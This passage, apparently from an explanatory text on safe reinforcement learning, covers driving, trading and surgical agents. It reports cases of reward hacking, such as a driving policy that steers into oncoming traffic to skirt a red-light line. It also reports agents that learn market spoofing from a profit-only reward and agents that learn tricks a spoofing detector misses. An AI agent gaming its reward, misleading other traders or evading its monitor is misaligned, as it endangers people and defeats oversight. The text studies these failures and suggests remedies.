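The reward explains only part of this gap. GIGAFLOW's network is ten times larger and was trained on CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies were not. The Tartu policies left the route in 45% of the scenarios and got stuck in 17%, sometimes halfway through a tight turn. On Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic, the Transformer came closer to GIGAFLOW, scoring 96.35% overall against 99.16%. It also roughly matched GIGAFLOW on collisions in CARLA, hitting 15 vehicles and one pedestrian across all three sets of routes.

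The simulator represents a red light as a colored line across the lane that enters the intersection. The line ends at the middle of the road, so a car can run the light without penalty by driving around it. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations by the Transformer, and in about 16% of them the car did this by moving into the oncoming lane. The maneuver avoids a small penalty but risks a head-on crash. It is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

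The other 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined running a red light differently. In training, a car lost reward only for touching the line while the light was red. CARLA also records a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the intersection. GIGAFLOW ran hardly any red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its designers modeled the lights and the penalty in much the same way. An agent therefore won't necessarily exploit a loophole, and a team has to check again after each retraining.

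Running a stop sign carried no penalty. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are far more common there, so the team treated every such line as a yield line, which a car may cross without stopping if nobody is coming. This produced many stop-sign violations in CARLA, and the team watched 117 of them. In 62%, the car had no one to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

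The policy also failed to learn right of way. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes on the Tartu map in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if neither slowed. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scene. The policy had learned to avoid crashing into copies of itself, but a human driver on the main road will expect the right of way.

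The reward also had no term for how a car should treat pedestrians. The policy stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of the scenes, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. The policy did learn some rules that the reward left out. In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once.

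Some of these gaps have simple remedies. The team suggests one penalty for running a red light from any lane and another for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Yielding is harder because the team has not found a general algorithm to determine whether a car yielded, so it suggests adding examples of human driving instead.

### When profit is the only reward

Profit is an obvious reward for a trading agent because it is easy to measure, but it includes profit from misleading other traders. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and it stays in the order book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. In *spoofing*, a trader who wants to sell first places a large limit order to buy, planning to cancel it. Other traders see the order, expect the price to rise and start buying, so the spoofer's real sell order fills sooner.

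Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out when a learning market maker will do this without any instruction to deceive. Their agent observes how many shares it holds, $q$, and whether the book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. It can place a small or large limit order on either side, trade at once at the price on offer, or do nothing. It cancels unfilled orders before the next step. Its objective is

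$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\left(Y_t-\alpha\,q_{t+1}^{2}\right)\right]$$

where $Y_t$ is the change in wealth, $\delta$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the designers penalize holding shares. Each action is harmless by itself. Manipulation is a sequence, in which an agent that already holds shares places a large buy order and follows it with a sell order.

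Cartea and colleagues derived the best possible policy, which any successful algorithm would approach, rather than training a particular algorithm. The policy includes manipulation for some values of $\alpha$ if large orders tilt the book, sell orders fill more often than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and buy orders fill more often than sell orders when it is sell-heavy. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 44% chance of filling within five seconds when the book was sell-heavy and a 58% chance when it was buy-heavy. Apple, Amazon and Intel met both fill-rate conditions at every time step tested, from half a second to five seconds. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, reached the same conclusion with six stocks.

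A high enough penalty $\alpha$ also makes manipulation unprofitable, because a large deceptive order may fill by accident and leave the agent with more shares than it wanted. Designers who lower $\alpha$ so that the agent can hold more stock may therefore unknowingly make manipulation the best policy.

Only the probabilities in this work came from Nasdaq, and no agent traded there. The 2024 version assumes that a large order always tilts the order book. García Arenas lets the order sometimes fail to do so and still finds manipulation. But other traders might learn to ignore such orders, which would change the probabilities.

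In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained an agent in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders. Ten of them predicted prices from the order book, so a spoofer could fool them. The agent learned Q-values in a table, without a neural network, and its only reward was profit after small transaction costs. A version that could only buy and sell immediately earned an average of $405 a day. When Byrd also let it place and cancel waiting orders, it learned to spoof and earned $61,764 a day, mostly from those ten traders.

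Byrd then trained a neural network to recognize spoofing in sequences of 20 orders and cancellations. Its output $\Theta$ runs from 0 for innocent sequences to 1 for spoofing. One version of the agent received a reduced reward for each profitable sale:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

A profit of $1,000 with a detector score of 0.9 therefore counted as $100. In another version, the detector scored each possible next action, and the agent became less likely to choose those that would make its recent history look like spoofing. The reduced reward lowered the average detector score from 0.755 to 0.072, with profits of about $20,000 a day. The other method lowered it to 0.043, with profits of about $22,000 a day.

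These profits are suspicious because they are about fifty times what the restricted agent earned, and the traders who read the order book lost almost fifty times as much as they did against that agent. The new agents may have found a milder trick that the detector did not recognize. Byrd trained the detector on a single hand-written spoofing strategy and acknowledges that it can only discourage behavior it recognizes. An agent that loses reward whenever a detector flags it will tend to learn tricks that the detector misses.

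Deep reinforcement learning agents have also learned to manipulate simulated markets. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a market in which large trades move the price only slightly more than small ones. Ten purchases of one unit each raise the price by ten steps, while a single sale of ten units lowers it by only 1.26 steps. An agent can therefore buy slowly to push the price up, then sell everything at the end. After 500 training episodes, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit this way when volatility was low or moderate. A conventional method that was given the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters from 500 orders lost money on average.

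No method made a significant profit when volatility was set to a level estimated from real Microsoft shares. The reward formula also gave the agent points for buying at each step, and when Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed its sign, the agent sold first instead. The pattern may therefore result as much from the formula and the forced sale at the end as from anything the agent discovered about the market.

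A trader can also profit by moving a *benchmark*, a published figure such as a closing price that determines what other contracts pay. Suppose a trader loses $10,000 by buying shares at bad prices just before the close but raises the closing price by 10 cents. If the trader also holds contracts whose value rises with the closing price of a million shares, those contracts pay an extra $100,000. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated manipulators, some following simple fixed strategies and others using deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly more from the benchmark, at the expense of those with the opposite position. A firm can remove this incentive by leaving such contracts out of the agent's reward.

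Execution agents have a weaker form of the same problem. The reward for RBC's Aiden depends on how its price compares with the market's volume-weighted average price, which includes Aiden's own trades. If an agent accounts for half the volume and pays $10.10 while everyone else pays $10.00, the average is $10.05, so the reward reflects only half of the extra cost.

### Laws that depend on intent

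The Dodd-Frank Act defines spoofing in US commodity markets as placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A firm that rewarded its agent only for profit may have had no such intent, and it is unclear what intent would mean for a table of Q-values. Byrd cites Commodity Futures Trading Commission guidance that excludes reckless trading from spoofing violations. Under that guidance, an agent that spoofs without anyone planning it might not break the rule, even though other traders lose as much money as they would to deliberate spoofing.

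Dou and colleagues used simulated traders to show a similar gap in the rules on collusion. Goldstein (2026) attributes this gap to the view that people would find it hard to keep colluding without explicit coordination.

García Arenas proposes a substitute for intent that a firm can calculate. After the agent places its large order, the firm compares the agent's expected profit if the order fills with its expected profit if the order does not fill. If the agent does better when the order stays unfilled, García Arenas classes the order as spoofing. If it does better when the order fills, the order is still manipulative, but the agent is using it to complete a quick purchase and sale. Both cases occur in the model, depending on $\alpha$. An agent with a critic could roughly estimate both profits, though the critic's errors could reverse the classification.

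Other laws put less weight on intent. García Arenas reads European market abuse rules and US securities law as prohibiting the misleading order itself, though US case law on spoofing is unclear. European rules also require firms to test that their algorithms do not behave in unintended ways. Firms in Europe therefore have a reason to check whether an algorithm has learned to spoof before they release it, whatever a court might later decide about intent.

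### A limit separate from the reward

A *constrained Markov decision process* spares designers from having to decide how many waypoints a collision is worth. The agent maximizes reward while a separately measured cost stays within a budget. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad C_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,c_{i,0}+\gamma c_{i,1}+\gamma^2 c_{i,2}+\cdots\bigr]\le b_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

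Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $c_{i,t}$ is the cost of kind $i$ at step $t$, and $b_i$ is the budget for that kind. In the merging example, the cost could be 1 for every second the car spends too close to the vehicle ahead, with a budget of 2 per trip.

The usual way to train such an agent is to combine reward and cost in a *Lagrangian*, a formula that subtracts a price for exceeding the budget. With one cost, it is

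$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi)-b\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first improves the policy at the current price, and then adjusts the price according to the measured cost $\hat{C}$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat{C}-b)\bigr)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the agent spends five seconds per trip too close to other cars. That is three seconds over the two-second budget, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.3, and following closely becomes less worthwhile. If the time later drops to one second, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1. The adjustments continue until the time settles near the budget, or until $\lambda$ reaches zero because the agent meets the budget without any penalty.

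The designers still make a safety decision, but in units that a traffic engineer or a surgeon can discuss. If $\lambda$ keeps rising and the cost stays above the budget, the algorithm has not found a policy that meets the limit, and the team learns this before release. Gu and colleagues warn that a budget of zero can ruin performance, while a loose one may not keep the agent safe. The agent exceeds its budget during training, while $\lambda$ is still adjusting, which is another reason to train in a simulator.

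With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a collision 30 seconds into a trip counts only 5% as much as one at the start, so an agent could meet the cost budget by postponing danger. For harms that are equally bad whenever they occur, designers should sum the cost over the whole trip without discounting.

Adding a separate limit doesn't fix a bad measurement. If the Tartu team had limited how often cars could cross the red line, the cars that drove around the line would have stayed within that limit too.

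### Averages that hide disasters

Suppose a policy receives a safety penalty of 0 in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and 100 in the remaining one. Its average penalty is 0.1, which is within a limit of 0.2. If a penalty of 100 represents a patient's death, this limit on the average allows a policy that kills one patient in every 1,000 episodes.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. Designers choose the share to look at, $\beta$. With $\beta = 1\%$, the worst ten of the 1,000 episodes include the disaster and nine that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 10. That is fifty times the budget, and the policy fails. For a random episode cost $C$, the general formula is

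$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}(C)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\bigr]\right\}$$

The number $\nu$ is a threshold, and the expectation counts only the cost above it. In the example, the best threshold is zero, and the formula gives $0.1/0.01=10$. The formula is useful in training because an algorithm can adjust $\nu$ together with the policy, without first sorting all possible episodes.

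Gu and colleagues also list a limit on probability, such as requiring at least 99% of episodes to stay within the budget. The policy in the example also passes this test, since 99.9% of its episodes have zero cost. It would still pass if the disaster had a cost of 10,000, but its CVaR would rise to 1,000. The size of rare losses matters in trading, where Byrd's spoofing agent had a high average profit but suffered rare, catastrophic losses, probably when someone accepted its deceptive orders.

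A CVaR estimate reflects a disaster only if it occurs in at least one sampled episode. A team that runs 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of missing an event that happens on average once in 1,000 episodes, and its CVaR estimate would then be zero. With 3,000 episodes, the chance of missing it falls to 5%. If the simulator cannot produce the disaster, running more episodes will not help.

### Choosing limits in each sector

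For driving, the crash rate of careful human drivers is a natural upper limit, but crashes are too rare to guide much of the training. Teams therefore also limit warning signs, such as hard braking or short gaps to the car ahead. Traffic law sets some limits at zero, such as the limit on running red lights. Training can only push violations toward zero, so enforcing such a limit also requires checking each action while the car is driving.

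In trading, limits come from the client's instructions and from how much the firm can afford to lose. A client with a $50 million order might accept an average shortfall of 0.1% but insist that the shortfall on the worst 1% of such orders average no more than 1%, or $500,000. This is a limit on CVaR, which bank capital rules call expected shortfall and apply to the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Firms can also limit the number of shares the agent holds, its share of trading volume and how often a spoofing detector flags it. The agent's holdings are simple to measure, but the limit on spoofing depends on how accurate the detector is.

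In surgery, the limits must apply at every moment, because if they applied only to an average over patients, gentle handling of 99 people could make up for a torn artery in the hundredth. A team can measure the force at which samples of a tissue tear and set the limit well below it. But force is an imperfect measure of injury, because inflamed or scarred tissue tears at a lower force. The surgeon may have to lower the limit for a particular patient, and for some patients the right choice is not to use the agent.

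Some harms are hard to measure in all three fields. Nobody has a reliable formula for whether a driver yielded or whether an order was meant to mislead. Nerve damage may appear weeks after an operation, long after the system receives its last reward. Patients also differ in how much risk they would accept for a smaller scar, and the patient should make that choice rather than the engineer. Human examples or a trained detector can cover part of what a formula misses. Where neither is reliable, the team can exclude the situation from the operating domain or leave the decision to a person.

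## Training in a simulator

A driving agent starts by making random decisions and has to crash many times before it learns not to. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained Apple's GIGAFLOW policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, which would take one driver 9,500 years. Their simulator ran 360,000 times faster than real time, so the training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics chips. It cost under $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. The same practice on public roads would kill people, and practicing with clients' money or on patients would do comparable harm.

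A simulator can also repeat rare events. A fleet may drive for months before a child runs out from behind a parked truck, but a simulator can stage the scene thousands of times an hour, varying the speed or distance each time. However, the agent also learns the simulator's errors.

### What each kind of simulator leaves out

Equations predict the movement of the agent's own car fairly well. The people around it are harder to simulate, and engineers have four main ways of doing it.

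The simplest way to simulate other traffic is to replay a recording. The other cars follow the paths that real drivers took, which is realistic until the agent does something that the original driver did not. If the agent brakes earlier, the recorded car behind drives into it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts collisions that the agent caused separately from the total.

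Recorded market data also do not react to what the agent does. Suppose the recording shows 1,000 shares on offer at $10.00 for a full minute, and the agent buys them all in the first second. In a real market those shares would be gone, and other sellers might raise their prices. In a plain replay, the same 1,000 shares are still on offer at $10.00 a second later, so the agent can buy 60,000 shares in a minute without moving the price. An agent trained this way will learn to trade far too aggressively. Similarly, a recording of an operation cannot show how the tissue would have moved if the robot had pulled in another direction.

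Engineers can instead write rules for how others behave. In driving, they often use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that speeds a car up toward its preferred speed and slows it down to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. These cars react, but only to what the formula covers. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the GIGAFLOW policy in the Waymax simulator, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They attribute 55.6% of these to rule-driven cars whose bad behavior made a collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the agent's car, 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision, and only the remaining five collisions to the policy. For surgery, engineers write equations for how tissue stretches, but they have to choose how stiff the tissue is.

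In the third approach, the simulated people are also agents, and they may learn at the same time. Byrd's and Dou's simulated traders are examples. An order changes the price in such a market because the other agents respond to it, but they may not respond as real traders would.

The fourth approach is a *learned world model*, a network trained on recordings to predict how a scene will develop after an action. Momenta's R7 learned to drive in such a model. The network can reproduce habits that nobody wrote down, but it is least reliable in situations that the recordings rarely cover. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) notes that Waymo's large public dataset contains very few cyclists and often lacks the state of the traffic lights. A model trained on that dataset has little basis for predicting what a cyclist will do.

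Engineers also have to decide whether the simulator should produce camera images. CARLA does, but it runs at only tens of frames per second. TerraZero represents the world as positions, speeds and road geometry instead, and simulates 1.3 million agent steps per second on one server chip. However, training without camera images doesn't prepare a policy for glare or a dirty lens.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used a simulator that draws every vehicle as a plain box and runs at 50,000 steps per second. They first used reinforcement learning to train a small teacher policy that receives exact positions. A larger student policy then drove from the box images and learned to copy what the teacher would have done in each situation the student encountered. Finally, they retrained the student's perception on real images and left its planning unchanged.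 In HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic images, the student scored 38.5 on average, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. On the hardest scenes, however, the student scored 21.6 and the network trained on human driving scored 32.5.

### Practicing on failures from real drives

*World Engine* (2026) describes a four-step method that combines recordings, rules and a learned model to make up for the shortage of dangerous moments in recorded driving.

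1. *Find failures.* The researchers trained a driving model by imitation on about 50,000 short scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of real drives. They then ran its planned paths against the replayed traffic and flagged every scene in which it hit something or left the road. This gave them 5,340 scenes.
2. *Reconstruct the scenes.* A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting rebuilds each scene from many soft-edged colored ellipsoids, fitted to the camera images and laser measurements. Moving objects are separate from the background, so the simulator can shift a car and draw what the cameras would see from a new position.
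3. *Generate dangerous variants.* A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic output in small steps, produces new movements for the surrounding traffic. The researchers can give a car a destination, such as the space just ahead of the agent, or steer the model toward near-collisions. One scene can yield hundreds of variants.
4. *Train further.* The agent practices in these scenes with rewards for safety, comfort and progress, and a penalty for departing from its original policy.

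The penalty in the fourth step protects ordinary driving skills, which the agent might otherwise lose while it practices emergencies. With $R$ for the return, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original policy and $w$ for the weight of the penalty, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R-w\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two policies give each action the same probability, and large if the new policy often takes actions the original almost never took. For a single decision, the best new policy comes from multiplying each action's original probability by $e^{r/w}$, where $r$ is the action's reward, and rescaling the results to add up to one.

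For example, when a car edges toward the agent's lane, the original policy brakes only 10% of the time, although braking earns three more points than keeping speed. The new policy brakes 98% of the time with $w=0.5$ and 69% with $w=1$. With $w=3$ it brakes only 23% of the time, because a heavy penalty preserves the original policy's faults as well as its skills.

The researchers tested several kinds of further training on 288 difficult scenes kept out of training. Each scene lasts four seconds, and the agent succeeds if it neither collides nor leaves the road. The progress score measures how well it moves along its route.

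| Further training on | Success | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recorded failures | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Replays of synthetic failures | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive scenes, no generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive scenes with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The improvement seems to be real, even though the test scenes are ones in which the original model was likely to fail. Almost any change to the model might appear to help on such scenes, but further training on ordinary scenes lowered the success rate. Training on synthetic replays prevented nearly as many failures as the full method, but the agent made much less progress. Adding generated traffic to the interactive scenes raised success by 11 percentage points and lowered progress by nine points, so part of the gain in safety probably came from driving more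 cautiously. The researchers estimate that imitation alone would need roughly ten times as much recorded driving to match the full method, but they extrapolated well beyond their data to get that figure.

The team also applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which runs in more than a million vehicles. The base model had learned from over 80,000 hours of driving in more than 100 cities. For the further training, the team mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. In simulated tests on the car's own computer, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%, the largest reported improvement, though this figure covers only 643 rare cases. In another set of 1,206 rare cases, collisions at intersections fell by 24.1% and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. Collisions also fell across 10,986 common cases, by 13.2% with moving objects and 20.0% with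 stationary ones, so the improvement in rare cases did not make everyday driving less safe.

The team then drove about 200 km in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The improved model completed the distance without human intervention. The base model needed one intervention, when it tried to accelerate as a car began to merge in front of it. This is the kind of error the method targets, but 200 km is too short to measure how often either model fails.

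*World Engine* lists several limits. The method can find only failures that resemble something in the logs. The images degrade when the agent strays far from the recorded path, as an agent in trouble tends to do. The traffic model simulates pedestrians and cyclists less faithfully than cars. Repeating the whole procedure tended to destabilize the smaller nuPlan model, so a team cannot assume that each round of correction will make its agent safer.

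### Learning to drive among copies

GIGAFLOW needs no recorded driving. It uses a form of self-play in which one network with six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 of them in each simulated world. The reward weights vary at random from one road user to the next, as in the Tartu study, and no road user can observe another's weights. As the policy improves, the traffic it trains against improves too.

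The agent learns nothing new from most of this experience, because cars spend much of their time going straight. The training algorithm discards up to 80% of it and keeps the moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. The finished policy beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks, including two based on real drives, without training on any of those benchmarks. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but the cars around it were driven by copies of the same policy.

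That average is a poor measure of how well a policy drives among people, because many different conventions can work equally well. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor will pass safely whether both keep left or both keep right, and a reward for avoiding collisions doesn't favor either. A policy trained among its own copies may settle on a convention that no human uses, and then do very well with those copies but badly with people who follow a different one. Cornelisse and colleagues call such conventions "alien", and point out that an agent could even learn to drive to its destination in reverse if the reward doesn't penalize it.

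A policy can also come to depend on other cars yielding. If the copies always brake for a car that forces its way into a gap, that car is never penalized, so training gives it no incentive to wait. In more than half of the Tartu right-of-way scenes, the car on the main road gave way, and the car that should have waited got through without a collision.

Cornelisse and colleagues found that a small amount of human driving data greatly reduced the collisions their agents caused. They rewarded the agents only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road, and gave them about 63 years of simulated practice. They also trained a second network to imitate a small sample of human driving, and penalized the agents for departing from it, much as *World Engine* does with its original policy. They tested the agents among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes. Agents trained without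 human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for those trained with 30 minutes of human driving. Using 30 hours brought no further improvement (0.8%). A pure imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

The 30 minutes made the agent leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. The replayed drivers couldn't react to the agent, so the test cannot show whether a real driver would find its behavior predictable.

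*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model of human driving instead of a small sample. Its agents earn more reward for actions that are likely under this model. They scored 0.741 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. They also ran more than nine times as fast as the imitation models, which makes them useful as simulated drivers for testing other policies.

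Competent drivers rarely crash, so Wu and colleagues added crash scenes to TerraZero by hand. Crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians appear at random among the self-play agents on real road maps. The resulting policy learned without human demonstrations and ranked first on both a standard nuPlan benchmark and a harder one made of unusual situations. It also learned to drive on the left on maps where traffic does so, without explicit instruction.

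It is not clear how much of this success depends on the copies. *DriveZero* (2026) compares an agent trained alone in several kinds of simulated traffic with versions that shared their policy with up to ten other vehicles. The self-play versions had no consistent advantage, even after twice as many training updates. Varied traffic that reacts to the agent may matter more than whether the other drivers are copies of it.

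*Cross-play* is a fairly easy way to find out whether a policy depends on familiar partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes this test, in which policies from separate training runs drive among each other. Each run starts from different random numbers, so it may arrive at different conventions. The paper's policies kept their advantage in cross-play and among replayed human drivers. A buyer can ask a supplier for both tests, and should worry if the score drops sharply in either.

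### The average world and the worst world

Varied traffic does not help if the simulator has the wrong value for something physical, such as the grip of the road. Engineers usually don't know the right value, so they train on many. This is *domain randomization*. At the start of each episode the simulator draws its unknown quantities, written together as $\xi$, from a distribution $\mu$ that the engineers have chosen. If $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in world $\xi$, training looks for the policy with the best average:

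$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\bigl[J_\xi(\pi)\bigr]$$

*Robust training* looks for the policy whose worst result is best, over a set of possible worlds $\Xi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;J_\xi(\pi)$$

The two can lead to different policies. In the following example, an agent on a freeway ramp has three possible policies. The engineers believe there is an 80% chance that the road is dry and a 20% chance that it is covered in wet leaves.

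| Policy | Dry road | Wet leaves | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge quickly | 10 | −10 | 6.0 | −10 |
| Merge slowly | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Wait on the ramp | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Domain randomization leads to the quick merge, while robust training leads to the slow one. The average that domain randomization optimizes depends on the engineers' estimate of how often leaves cover the road. If they raised that estimate from 20% to anything above 26%, domain randomization would lead to the slow merge too. Choosing the distribution $\mu$ is therefore a safety decision, as is choosing the weights in a reward function.

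Robust training needs no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which worlds the engineers include. If they add a world with black ice in which the slow merge scores −5, waiting on the ramp has the best worst case. The agent will then never merge, even if black ice occurs only once in a million trips. Waiting isn't safe either, because a car that stops at the end of a ramp may be hit from behind, but a simulator without traffic on the ramp would not include this risk.

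A policy can also meet a safety budget on average across simulated worlds but exceed it in some of them. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1 in nine simulated worlds and 11 in the tenth. Its average cost is 2, which meets a budget of 2. But the agent will work in only one real world, and if that world resembles the tenth, its cost will be more than five times the budget.

### Caution where the simulators disagree

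As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep the average but add a penalty for situations in which the randomized simulators make different predictions. At each step, $n$ simulators with different settings start from the same state $s$, take the same action $a$ and each produce a next state. The method measures how widely these next states spread and adds the result to the cost $c$:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+w\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\bigl(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\bigr)$$

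Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the value of quantity $j$ (such as a speed or an angle) in the next state from simulator $i$, and $w$ sets how cautious the agent should be. The agent must keep the enlarged cost within the original budget.

For example, four simulators might predict how fast a small car will slide sideways in a turn. For a gentle turn, they predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 meters per second. The variance is 0.005, so the penalty is negligible. For a sharp turn, they predict 1, 2, 4 and 5 meters per second. The variance is now 2.5, so the agent receives a large penalty even if none of the four simulated cars crashed. The disagreement among the simulators is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty about the road.

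As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, after training entirely in simulation. SPiDR kept the safety penalty within the allowed limit on both real machines. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. The SPiDR car also did its task better, because the car trained with ordinary domain randomization drove so fast that it often overshot the target. On the robot, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while another robust method, RAMU, followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The differences are large, but each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the robot.

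The extra caution added little training time, even with 32 simulators per step, and eight were enough to keep safety violations within the allowed limit on three simulated robots. The method also worked on a simple balancing task in which the policy received only grayscale images, although the penalty still used the simulator's exact state.

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way will meet its budget in the real world if the penalty is at least as large as the harm the simulator's errors can do. Nobody can check that condition without real data, so a team still has to judge whether its $w$ is large enough. If $w$ is too large, the agent may avoid situations that are safe but hard to simulate. In surgery, an agent that will barely touch the tissue gives the surgeon a poor view and may prolong the operation. A market maker that refuses to trade whenever prices are uncertain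 earns nothing on the days when clients most need it.

Agreement among simulators is also weak evidence that they are right. If every version leaves out bleeding, all of them will predict a dry field after a cut, and the penalty will be close to zero. Randomizing tissue stiffness does not fix this. However, SPiDR was still the only method to stay within budget in one simulated test where the training simulator left out some of the test car's physics. A slower car has more room for error, including errors from effects that nobody modeled.

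To use this method, a trading firm would have to compare its simulators' average predictions instead of single draws. Simulated prices move at random, so single draws would differ even if every setting were the same. The agent would then avoid situations that are merely random as well as those that are poorly understood.

### A market with unknown settings

Market simulators have to model how a trade changes the price, and in most markets this is a guess. *SAiFE-gym* (Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues, 2026) simulates *automated market makers*, for which part of this effect is known exactly. An automated market maker is a program on a blockchain that holds a pool of two assets and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. In the simplest version, the product of the two amounts stays constant.

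In a pool with 100 ether and 200,000 digital dollars, the price is $2,000 per ether. If someone pays in 20,000 dollars, the pool must end up with $100\times 200{,}000/220{,}000\approx 90.9$ ether, so the buyer receives 9.1, at an average price of $2,200. The new price is $2,420. No simulator of a stock exchange can calculate the effect of an order with such certainty, because the effect depends on what other traders decide to do.

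The agent in these simulations supplies assets to the pool and earns a share of the trading fees. It chooses a price range in which its assets are available. A narrow range brings in more fees for the same money, but the price moves out of it sooner, and moving the range costs a fixed fee. The reward is the change in the agent's wealth minus a penalty for holding the riskier asset, similar to the market maker's objective in Cartea and colleagues' work.

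The behavior of the other traders still comes from assumptions. Orders arrive randomly at a base rate of 450 in each direction. Traders also react to any gap between the pool's price and the price elsewhere. If the pool's price is 0.05 above the price elsewhere, the rate of sell orders rises by 200 and the rate of buy orders falls by 200, which pushes the price back. More assets near the current price attract more orders, so the agent's choices affect how much business it gets.

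For domain randomization, the simulator draws the volatility of the outside price (between 0.01 and 0.05) and the base rate of orders (between 300 and 600) at the start of each episode. The agent observes neither number and has no memory, so it can't infer them from recent events and has to find a compromise that does well on average. Chionas and colleagues suggest that a network with memory could adapt to the market it is in.

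They compare this agent with one trained at fixed values and with a simple rule that recenters its range at regular intervals. They test 20 combinations of volatility and order rate, 11 of them outside the training range, such as a volatility of 0.06 or an order rate of 800. Testing outside the range is good practice because results inside it don't show how quickly a policy fails beyond it.

But even the 11 outside points vary only the two numbers the designers had already thought of. In the simulator, every trade has the same size, the fee for moving the range never changes, and no rival supplier learns to respond to the agent, although everyone on a real blockchain can see what it does. A team can easily widen the range of a known quantity, but it has to discover factors the simulator leaves out another way, for instance by asking traders what went wrong in their worst weeks.

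### From a simulator to a live animal

In a 2025 paper in *Science Robotics*, Yonghao Long, Qi Dou and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong used reinforcement learning to train policies in SurRoL, a simulator for surgical robots. They then ran the policies on a real surgical robot without further training, first on animal tissue and later in surgery on a live animal. The university had developed SurRoL with Johns Hopkins University and released it to other researchers in 2021.

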